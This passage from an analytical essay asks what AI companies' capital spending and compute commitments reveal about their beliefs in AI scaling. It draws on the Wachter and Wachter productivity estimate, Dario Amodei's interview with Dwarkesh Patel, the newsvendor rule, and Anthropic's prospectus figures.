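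At least one hyperscaler, Alphabet, has since begun selling shares on a large scale. Its stock sales in the third quarter of 2026 raised about a quarter as much as it spent on capex. Its managers may have thought the share price was high, or they may have preferred not to borrow all the money they needed. A wave of share sales would have to show up in total share sales and new listings across the market, not just at one company. But if other hyperscalers start selling shares to pay for data centers, Lamont's main reason for choosing yellow over red will no longer apply.

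## Working backward from a spending figure to a belief

Estimating what companies believe from what they spend requires a model of how much a company would spend under each possible belief. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, made the most explicit attempt to do this for AI in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They estimated that AI capital would have to become about 2.7 times more productive for the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even.

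### How $2,452 billion becomes a factor of 2.7

In the model, the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K, meaning data centers and chips, and on its productivity z:

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α, with α = 1/3.

Doubling only the capital raises output by just 26%, so each extra data center earns less than the one before. A company that maximizes its value keeps building until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter set depreciation at 25% a year and the required return at 15%, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year.

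A rise in productivity makes every data center earn more, which gives the company room to build. The best amount of capital is

K* = z × [α / (r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α)),

where r is the required return and δ is depreciation. Nothing inside the brackets depends on productivity, so capital rises in proportion to z. If productivity triples, the company wants three times as much capital.

This is also why the estimate does not depend on the required return, r. Companies whose investors demand 10% will own more capital than companies whose investors demand 20%, but by the same proportion before and after the jump in productivity. So r cancels when the later amount is divided by the earlier one.

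It remains to work out how much capital the companies have been adding. They spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out or became obsolete that year, which puts the total at $620 billion before the boom. Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor m. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of their old capital and buy enough to multiply the total by m. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger total. Over the four years they spend

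620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75).

Actual and expected capex for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the two equal gives

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter contrasted this 2.7-fold jump with a typical productivity increase of 5%. The companies' earnings would also have to grow roughly 2.7-fold by 2030 to justify the investment. The jump applies only to AI capital, which is a small part of the economy, so without any further jumps it would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. That is still much more than most economists estimate when they add up the tasks AI can take over.

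### What the estimate depends on

The factor of 2.7 measures what the companies believe only if they expect their last dollar of capex to break even. A caller asked Jessica Wachter whether the paper assumes that the investments are rational, and she replied, "That is absolutely true." Managers who want to please investors may accept less than break-even. If they began to accept projects worth 87 cents per dollar spent, as in the earlier example of an overvalued company, they would want 23% more capital without any change in productivity. The same capex would then imply a factor of 2.2.

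Cheaper financing would have almost the same effect, because the required return cancels out only if it stays constant. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would make their estimate too low.

The estimate also relies on a forecast for 2027, which makes up 44% of the four-year total. No company had published capex guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter projected $1,090 billion from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

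The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The published figure and the one for slower depreciation are Wachter and Wachter's own, and the others come from putting different numbers into their equations.

| Assumption | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 times |
| Capex in 2027 is the same as in 2026 | 2.4 times |
| Only 2024-2026 capex counts | 2.0 times |
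| Capital loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 times |
| The required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 times |
| Half of the 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 times |

Wachter and Wachter keep 2.7 as their main figure even when they assume slower depreciation, arguing that the figure represents a real change in productivity. This is hard to accept, because their only source for the number is a formula that uses depreciation as an input.

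A smaller problem is that their data switch from fiscal to calendar years for Microsoft, leaving out about $49 billion that Microsoft spent in the second half of 2025. Including it raises the result only from 2.69 to 2.73. The timing of the spending matters more, because companies in the model do most of their building in the first year, while actual capex has accelerated every year since 2023. Tracking the capital year by year, with the same depreciation, gives about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting amount.

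So the method supports "at least double" much better than 2.7. Even "at least double" is a substantial finding for anyone who accepts the break-even assumption.

Wachter and Wachter also did the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor:

| Company | 2022 capex ($ billions) | 2024-2027 capex ($ billions) | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
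| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |

The figure is lowest for Amazon, which spends the most, and highest for Oracle, which spends the least. This ranking mostly reflects where each company started in 2022, when Amazon's capex paid for warehouses as well as servers and Oracle had hardly begun to build. It doesn't show that Oracle's executives expect three times as much from AI as Amazon's do.

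### Overoptimism, races and timing

Wachter and Wachter discuss two main reasons their estimate could be misleading. One is that the investment may be a bubble, like the late-1990s boom in fiber-optic cable, when companies built far more capacity than customers turned out to need. If so, 2.7 is wrong as an estimate of productivity but could still be an accurate estimate of what managers believe.

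The other is a winner-take-all race, in which the companies invest as though they will win market shares that add up to more than the whole market. This is a more serious problem for inferring beliefs about AI, because part of the capex reflects what each company hopes to take from the others. Calculating a separate figure for each company does not remove that part. Wachter and Wachter add that the estimate could also be too low, for instance if managers are timid or restricting supply to protect a monopoly.

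Their most important assumption for the question of scaling is that the capex of 2024 to 2027 is a response to a jump in productivity that happened before 2024. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the companies are playing "catch up". If that is right, the spending shows that managers think AI was already worth far more capital than they had given it. It is not evidence that they expect the next model to be better.

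In their model, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not derive it from capex.

The same equations can produce the same demand for capital from expectations alone. If productivity had not risen at all but companies saw a 50% chance that it would rise almost fivefold next year, they would also want 2.7 times as much capital. The spending would then be a bet on better AI, while in Wachter and Wachter's version it is a response to AI that already works. An outsider cannot tell from total spending which explanation is right.

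The model also has a single product with a fixed price, so anything that lets a data center earn more counts as productivity, including a surge of new customers or a rise in rents. The calculation assumes that companies expect to break even, and its result is closest to a figure for the return claim.

### Why Anthropic did not buy more

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started instead from a stated belief and asked why the spending was not larger. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning vast numbers of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. He put the chance of this within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years.

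Patel pointed out that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected it soon should want the biggest data center it could get. Yet Amodei had presented Anthropic as more careful than its competitors about buying computing power. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared the $50 billion that Anthropic had said it would spend on American AI infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026. Anthropic has since made much larger commitments, but the puzzle of why a company with that expectation would hold back does not depend on the exact amount.

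Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in money. Trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after the "geniuses", or conceivably five. A lab has to order data centers one or two years before it needs them.

Amodei then gave an example. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. But if revenue turned out to be $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth, extraordinary for almost any other company, would bring in only $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill.

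Patel objected that a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because it could start its own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei answered that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in research, and asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion.

Patel eventually said that Amodei's caution made sense, but would make equal sense for someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that it was hard to imagine the industry not reaching trillions in revenue before 2030. He also argued that the industry's total spending did fit his view. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts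 in 2029. At $10-15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3-4.5 trillion a year.

Amodei's projection for the industry does not fully answer Patel's question, which was about one company. Amodei has seen far more unreleased AI research than almost any investor, but an outsider who knew only how much computing power Anthropic was buying could not have told whether he expected the geniuses in two years or ten.

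### The newsvendor rule

A standard result from operations research explains why. A newsvendor has to decide each morning how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Too few papers means lost sales, and too many means waste. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, give the best quantity Q as the one for which

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

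F(Q) is the probability that demand will be no higher than Q. Cu is the cost of being one unit short, and Co is the cost of having one unit too many. The rule comes from weighing the expected benefit of buying one more newspaper against its expected cost. The extra copy sells with probability 1 − F(Q), which avoids a loss of Cu, and goes unsold with probability F(Q), which costs Co. Buying more raises expected profit until (1 − F(Q)) × Cu equals F(Q) × Co.

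If an unsold paper and a missed sale cost the same, F(Q) is one half, and the vendor should buy the median of the forecast. If an unsold paper costs four times as much as a missed sale, F(Q) is one fifth, and the vendor should buy only the 20th percentile, which demand has an 80% chance of exceeding.

Suppose the product is computing power instead of papers. An optimistic company thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 billion to $600 billion, and a pessimistic one thinks the range is $50 billion to $300 billion. The table shows how much each should buy, in billions of dollars.

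| Cost of errors | Percentile to buy | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity costs four times as much as a shortage | 20th | 200 | 100 |
| Equal costs | 50th | 350 | 175 |
| A shortage costs four times as much as idle capacity | 80th | 500 | 250 |

Two companies with the optimist's forecast can differ in spending by $300 billion. A pessimist who fears shortages will spend $50 billion more than an optimist who fears idle capacity, so the company with less faith in AI can spend more.

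Amazon and Anthropic probably face very different costs from building too much. Amazon's other businesses could absorb the loss, but a large enough mistake would have bankrupted Anthropic in early 2026. The simple rule understates this difference because it treats every idle unit as equally costly, while the unit that bankrupts a company costs far more than the one before it.

Patel and Amodei in effect disagreed about these costs as well as about forecasts. If a lab can use spare computing capacity for valuable research, that capacity costs it little and it should buy more. Spare capacity is expensive if the research brings diminishing returns and lenders want to be paid in the meantime, though being able to rent it out would reduce the cost.

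The rule also explains how Amodei's caution could fit a ten-year forecast. Suppose one person sees a 20% chance that a lab's revenue in 2028 will be below $200 billion and a 50% chance that it will exceed $1 trillion. Another agrees on the 20% chance but is certain that revenue will not exceed $400 billion. If idle capacity is four times as costly as a shortage, both should buy enough computing power to serve $200 billion of revenue. The first person's belief that revenue could exceed $1 trillion does not change the purchase.

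Amodei came close to stating the rule at a New York Times event in December 2025. According to Sources' newsletter report *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount it could be confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario". If this were literally a newsvendor's choice, each unit of idle capacity would cost Anthropic nine times as much as each unit of shortage.

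But Amodei was talking about whether Anthropic could pay its bills, and he said its profit margins determined how much room it had. In a simplified example he gave Patel, a lab spends $100 billion on computing power, uses half of it for research, and earns $150 billion from the other half. With only $100 billion in revenue, it could still cover the cost of the computing power. A lab with margins like these can therefore buy enough computing power to serve more demand than it expects in a bad year without risking bankruptcy, so Anthropic may have been less cautious than the 10th percentile suggests.

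### Shortages, profits and a hospital

A company that buys only enough capacity to meet the 20th percentile of its demand forecast will run short 80% of the time, even if the forecast is well calibrated. This makes statements such as Microsoft's "demand that exceeds supply" harder to interpret. They may mean that demand surprised the company, or that it chose to risk a shortage because idle data centers would have cost more.

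Amodei told Patel that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it, because they buy computing power in advance. Patel asked whether Anthropic's plan to be profitable from 2028 meant that it was systematically buying too little. Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict. But a cautious buyer should expect demand to exceed its capacity more often than not, and so should expect to be profitable more often than one that buys for the median demand forecast.

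Olivares and colleagues tried working backward from a hospital's decisions about how much operating-room time to reserve for 258 heart operations. Reserving too much left the room idle, and reserving too little made staff work late. From the times reserved and the times the operations took, they estimated how the hospital weighed idle time against overrun. The median estimate was that the hospital gave an idle hour 1.6 to 1.8 times as much weight as an hour of overrun.

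That was surprising, because earlier research suggested that overtime should cost more than idle time. Olivares and colleagues concluded that biased forecasts probably explained part of the result. Operations with several procedures overran 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for simpler ones, which suggested overconfidence about difficult cases. Surgeons also had a reason to give short estimates, which helped them fit their patients into the schedule.

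Even with hundreds of decisions and a known outcome for each, the researchers needed outside information to tell a hospital that disliked idle rooms from one that was bad at forecasting. Olivares and colleagues also note that if every case is alike and the decision is always the same, many combinations of forecast and cost explain it equally well. Estimating beliefs from AI capex is harder still because there are only a handful of companies, each sets one main budget a year, and nobody yet knows how much demand there will be for most of the data centers they are building.

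Inferring a belief from spending is also easier if the decision maker actually made a forecast. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. He competes with those companies, so this is weak evidence about them, but an outsider couldn't easily check whether he is right.

Comparing a company with its own past is safer than comparing it with another company, because what its mistakes would cost often changes more slowly than its forecasts. If Meta raises its budget by half in a year when its finances and competitors have hardly changed, a more optimistic forecast is a reasonable explanation. Conditions have seldom been that stable since 2023. Alphabet's recent share sales and borrowing, for instance, may well have changed what an idle data center would cost it.

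## What the spending bets on: better models, more use or market share

An outsider who knew how much demand Alphabet or Meta expected would still not know what the demand was for, because the same data center can train new models, run research experiments, answer customers' requests, choose advertisements or be rented to another company. One way to separate these bets is to ask which would still be profitable if nobody could make a more capable AI model than today's.

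### Five uses for the same chips

Labs would have little reason to train larger models or build bigger clusters of chips, though they might still train smaller models to match the existing ones at lower cost.

Research experiments, in which labs test ideas on a small scale before a major training run, would keep more of their value because researchers use some of them to find cheaper ways to run existing models. Heavy spending on experiments is also ambiguous evidence about scaling. A lab would run more of them to prepare for a bigger model, but it might also do so if bigger models had been disappointing and it needed another approach.

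Running existing models for customers would keep bringing in more than it costs for some time. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving customers cost it $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI's margin was much thinner. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion of it on inference.

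These margins might not last if the best models stopped improving, because competitors would catch up and charge less. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. A lab may therefore need better models to keep its market share, even if customers overall would keep buying the existing ones. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to develop better AI faster.

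AI spending on advertising and search would pay off even if chatbots never improved. Meta and Google use recommender systems, AI models that choose what to show each user. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a better recommender that raised this by 1% would be worth more than $2 billion a year. Some of this spending is still a bet on scaling, because Meta has reported gains from training larger recommenders.

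Renting capacity to others is profitable as long as the tenants keep paying, which depends on what they are betting on and whether they could stay in business if they were wrong.

### How the labs divide their computing power

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, though press reports of it conflict. Kahn compares the $2.4 billion for serving customers with $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, which makes a total of $12.1 billion. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives Anthropic's entire computing bill for the half-year as $8.9 billion, and figures from the research firm Sacra imply the same total. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries.

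Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. If all of the $2.4 billion was for computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of the total, was left for everything else.

The table compares this with earlier estimates by Epoch AI, in billions of dollars.

| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share for research and training |
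|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 6.5 | about 2.4 | about 73% |

Some rows are more reliable than others. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs across years. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI worked out the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

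OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest a larger share for research than Epoch AI's estimate does. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for costs of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. If both sums were mainly for computing power, 64% of that spending went to research.

Only a small part of research spending goes to the final training runs that produce released models. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. That implies a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports a similar pattern at two Chinese labs,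 MiniMax and Z.ai.

Both labs have put at least half of their computing budgets into developing models. They would have little reason to do this if they thought progress was over. But most of that money goes on experiments and other development work, and this spending is weaker evidence that they expect *larger* training runs to be worthwhile.

### Demand changes the plan

A lab's accounts show how it used its computing power, which may differ from what it planned when it placed the order. Amodei explained in the interview with Patel that once the capacity a lab ordered is running, customer demand determines how much of it is left for research.

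Suppose a lab orders 100 units of computing power and expects customers to use half, leaving the rest for its researchers. If customers want 70, the lab makes more money and its researchers get 30. If customers want only 30, the lab loses money and its researchers get 70. The lab's order and beliefs are the same in both cases, so an outsider could easily mistake a high research share caused by disappointing sales for strong faith in scaling.

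Weak sales cannot explain Anthropic's figures for early 2026, because its revenue in the first half was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Its cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in about six times as much revenue as before, which left more computing power for research.

A lab can also rent more capacity at short notice instead of taking it from researchers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments. That was about half of its computing bill. Anthropic said this capacity cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Paying extra for immediate capacity is good evidence that a lab has an urgent use for it, but the total does not show whether researchers or customers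 got the chips.

### Most AI chips work elsewhere

Even if a lab's split were certain, it would not apply to the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20-30% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Other companies' models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

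If the five labs had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power and used roughly 60% of it for research and training, as these estimates suggest, about 24% of the total went directly into making better models. Less than half of that, or under 12% of the total, would have gone into final training runs. These shares are uncertain because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their computing power. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, has estimated that training at Google DeepMind takes about 40% of Google's computing capacity, which would raise the 24% by a few points.

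About half of Google's AI computing power went to its cloud business in 2025, and the company expected slightly more than half to go there in 2026. The cloud share includes both capacity rented to outsiders and businesses' use of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work, including serving its models, took 46% of Google's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The range for Meta's Superintelligence Labs is wider, from 33% to 81%. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but it then began hiring heavily for AI research.

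The leading labs probably account for a growing share of capex. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70% a year. If this continues, the labs' plans will explain more of total capex, which will make it somewhat better evidence of what the labs believe.

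### What a cloud provider with signed customers believes

Hyperscalers have strong evidence that customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and prices are harder for companies to exaggerate than unmet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

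Shortages can reduce capex even when a company hasn't lost faith in AI. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries".

A shortage shows that customers want computing power now, but some of those customers are labs that want it for research. A cloud provider counts both a lab's training run and a bank's use of a chatbot as customer demand. If labs stopped believing in scaling, part of this demand would disappear.

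Cloud providers also have a backlog, meaning revenue from signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. A backlog mostly shows a provider's confidence in particular customers rather than in AI generally. Google could do well from its contract with Anthropic even if it is wrong about scaling, provided that Anthropic keeps enough customers to pay. If OpenAI built the better models and took those customers, Google could lose money on the contract despite being right about scaling.

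Anthropic's prospectus gives an idea of how much growth its suppliers are counting on. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects about $448 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030. That is about $105 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

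If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $435 billion in all, before paying any staff. That is slightly less than the commitments due by then, so revenue needs to grow, but far more slowly than it has been. A supplier could reasonably expect that much growth from wider use of today's models, but would have to be more optimistic about the other half of Anthropic's commitments, which fall due after 2030.

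Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing. The terms of such contracts affect who would lose money if demand fell short, but even a strict contract protects the supplier only if the customer can pay.

### Counting the same belief twice

A large part of the backlog comes from two labs. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

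The labs' own commitments show the same concentration. By November, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. OpenAI's commitments were $750 billion in September, according to *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Together, these commitments are more than twice what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend on capex in 2026. But the labs have many years to pay, and not all of the money will go to hyperscalers, since Anthropic's total also covers leased chips and its own data centers.

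If Google builds a data center only because Anthropic has ordered the computing power, Google's capex reflects Anthropic's belief and isn't separate evidence of what Google thinks about scaling. Counting both companies as believers in AI would then count Anthropic's belief twice.

Counting a lab's order and the data center built to fill it as separate evidence can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that scaling will continue, and thinks labs are twice as likely to place a huge order if it will than if it won't. The order raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Counting Google's data center as separate evidence of the same strength would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if Google would have built it for any customer with a signed contract, the odds should stay at 67%.

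A provider's decision to build for a lab can add some evidence about scaling. Google can use what it learns from its own models to judge whether Anthropic will be able to pay, and it could refuse the order or ask for money up front. Oracle knows less about model progress, so its willingness to build for a lab mainly reflects what it thinks of the lab's finances.

The concentration also makes providers vulnerable to bad news about a single customer. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue barely grew from July to September. Blodget thinks this is one reason share prices are falling at smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which have borrowed heavily because they expected demand to grow rapidly.

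### What a company can do with a data center it no longer needs

Builders take less risk if they can use a data center for something else. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning one. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. A building with a power connection can hold several generations of chips, and later generations can do different work from the first.

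Companies can also use the same chips either to train models or to serve customers. To train a large model, engineers connect tens of thousands of chips through a very fast network, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. To serve customers, they can divide these chips into small groups that work independently. This leaves some of the expensive network unused, but the chips still earn money.

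Turning serving capacity into training capacity is harder, because a lab cannot easily train one very large model across small sites that are far apart. But some training consists largely of having a model attempt many problems and learn from the results. Smaller sites can generate those attempts, so a company that builds serving capacity could still use it to improve models.

xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how far reuse can go. xAI used the site for its own models and then rented all of it to Anthropic in 2026, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site, Epoch AI reports. A cluster that looked like a bet on one lab's models became a source of rent within a few years.

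A company that expects to find such a tenant can build with less confidence in demand. In the earlier break-even example, doubling the share of the cost the company could recover lowered the probability of demand it needed from 23% to 9%. But Colossus 1 found a tenant while other labs were short of capacity. If scaling stopped working for everyone, the amount that owners of training clusters could recover would depend on how quickly ordinary use was growing.

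### Ranking the evidence

The types of spending below run from the most specific bet on scaling to the least.

| Type of spending | Value if models stopped improving today | What else could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A very large single-site cluster for training one model | Low until the owner finds another use | Serving customers, or renting it to another lab |
| Computing power for a lab's research experiments | Low to moderate | Cheaper ways to run existing models, or a search for alternatives to scaling |
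| Cloud capacity built for an AI lab | Depends on whether the lab can still pay | The lab's existing business and cash |
| Regional capacity for serving customers | High at first, then dependent on use and prices | Wider use of existing models |
| Chips for advertising and search | High | Higher revenue from existing users |
| Land, buildings and power connections | High if the site suits other tenants | Almost any computing business |

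A single-site cluster ranks first as evidence of a bet on better models because it is worth its extra cost mainly to a company that wants to train a model too large for its existing sites. A huge site may still hold many separate groups of chips that serve customers, so size alone is not enough. The evidence is stronger if the owner has paid for a network that lets all the chips work on one model, and stronger still if it chose a location too remote to serve customers well.

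Labs spend more on research computing than on final training runs, but it ranks second because it is a bet on finding improvements of any kind. Capacity built for a lab ranks above regional serving capacity only because labs use so much of what they rent for research. A data center that Google builds for Anthropic's researchers may be as specific a bet on better models as one that Anthropic builds itself, but it mostly reflects Anthropic's beliefs.

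Hyperscalers do not publish their capex in these categories, so outsiders have to look at individual projects. For example, Epoch AI used satellite images to help estimate the size of the Arizona cluster where it thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Such images can show how big a site is and how fast it is being built, but not how the chips inside are connected or what they are used for.

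## How binding the commitments are and who bears the loss

A purchase commitment can be much less binding than its size suggests. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX, nearly $45 billion over three years to use xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reported that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, leaving would have cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the total.

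### What it costs to walk away

The table orders commitments roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Commitment | What it costs to leave | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced intention | Embarrassment, perhaps a lower share price | Capex guidance |
| Letter of intent | Legal fees, lost time and sometimes a deposit | A preliminary deal with a landlord |
| Capacity option | The fee paid for the option | A right to rent the next building on a site |
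| Cancelable contract | Payments during the notice period, plus any exit fee | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Minimum-spend contract | Whatever part of the minimum is still unspent | Anthropic and Google |
| Lease | The remaining rent, less what a new tenant would pay | Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom |
| Money already spent | The cost, less what the asset would sell for | A finished data center |

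The order is approximate, because a tenant with a long lease on a popular building may find someone to take over the lease, while a customer with a smaller minimum-spend contract may have nothing to resell.

Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. If it falls short with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. It can end each agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Because Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), the $276.2 billion total is a firm commitment but not yet a debt.

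Anthropic has since expanded the SpaceX deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic cannot cancel one part before January 2027 or the other before March, and must then give 90 days' notice. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Even if Anthropic paid that rate from December through June, it would owe about $22 billion, or 18% of the maximum.

A short exit clause does not necessarily mean the customer has doubts. SpaceX can leave too, and it may want the chips back for its own models. Anthropic may have preferred a longer contract but accepted this one because it needed computing power quickly.

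### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different figures for what Anthropic had promised to spend. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September, covered a draft prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* covered an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 10. Most of the differences come from what each total includes.

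| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | KSL | Cloud contracts, chip leases and chip supply from six partners |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts only, including newer ones |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Computing commitments of all kinds |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase commitments and leases, including data centers |

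The $475 billion is the easiest figure to break down. The October prospectus gives Google's minimum as $114.5 billion. Adding the amounts for Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX brings the total to $389.9 billion, and contracts with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda make up most of the rest. The maximum for SpaceX is about a quarter of the $475 billion, and Anthropic could cancel most of that quarter.

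The draft prospectus also listed $161.2 billion of chip leases from Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips. The October version estimated another $125-150 billion for capacity using those chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Adding both to the $475 billion gives $761-786 billion, and Kahn and Mowshowitz probably reached their totals in roughly this way. An earlier estimate of $750 billion, in Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, included up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

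The November total is larger mainly because it covers more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that the total includes about $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not begun by the end of September. Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports a nearly identical total from a week earlier, of which about $213.8 billion was cancelable or conditional. Roughly three quarters was neither. AIStockWire, which excludes data center leases, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, about half of the November total. By either count, Anthropic's commitments are far firmer than the SpaceX contract alone would suggest.

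The payments are also spread out until 2045, so Anthropic and its suppliers will have many chances to renegotiate. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about as much as Anthropic's current annual revenue.

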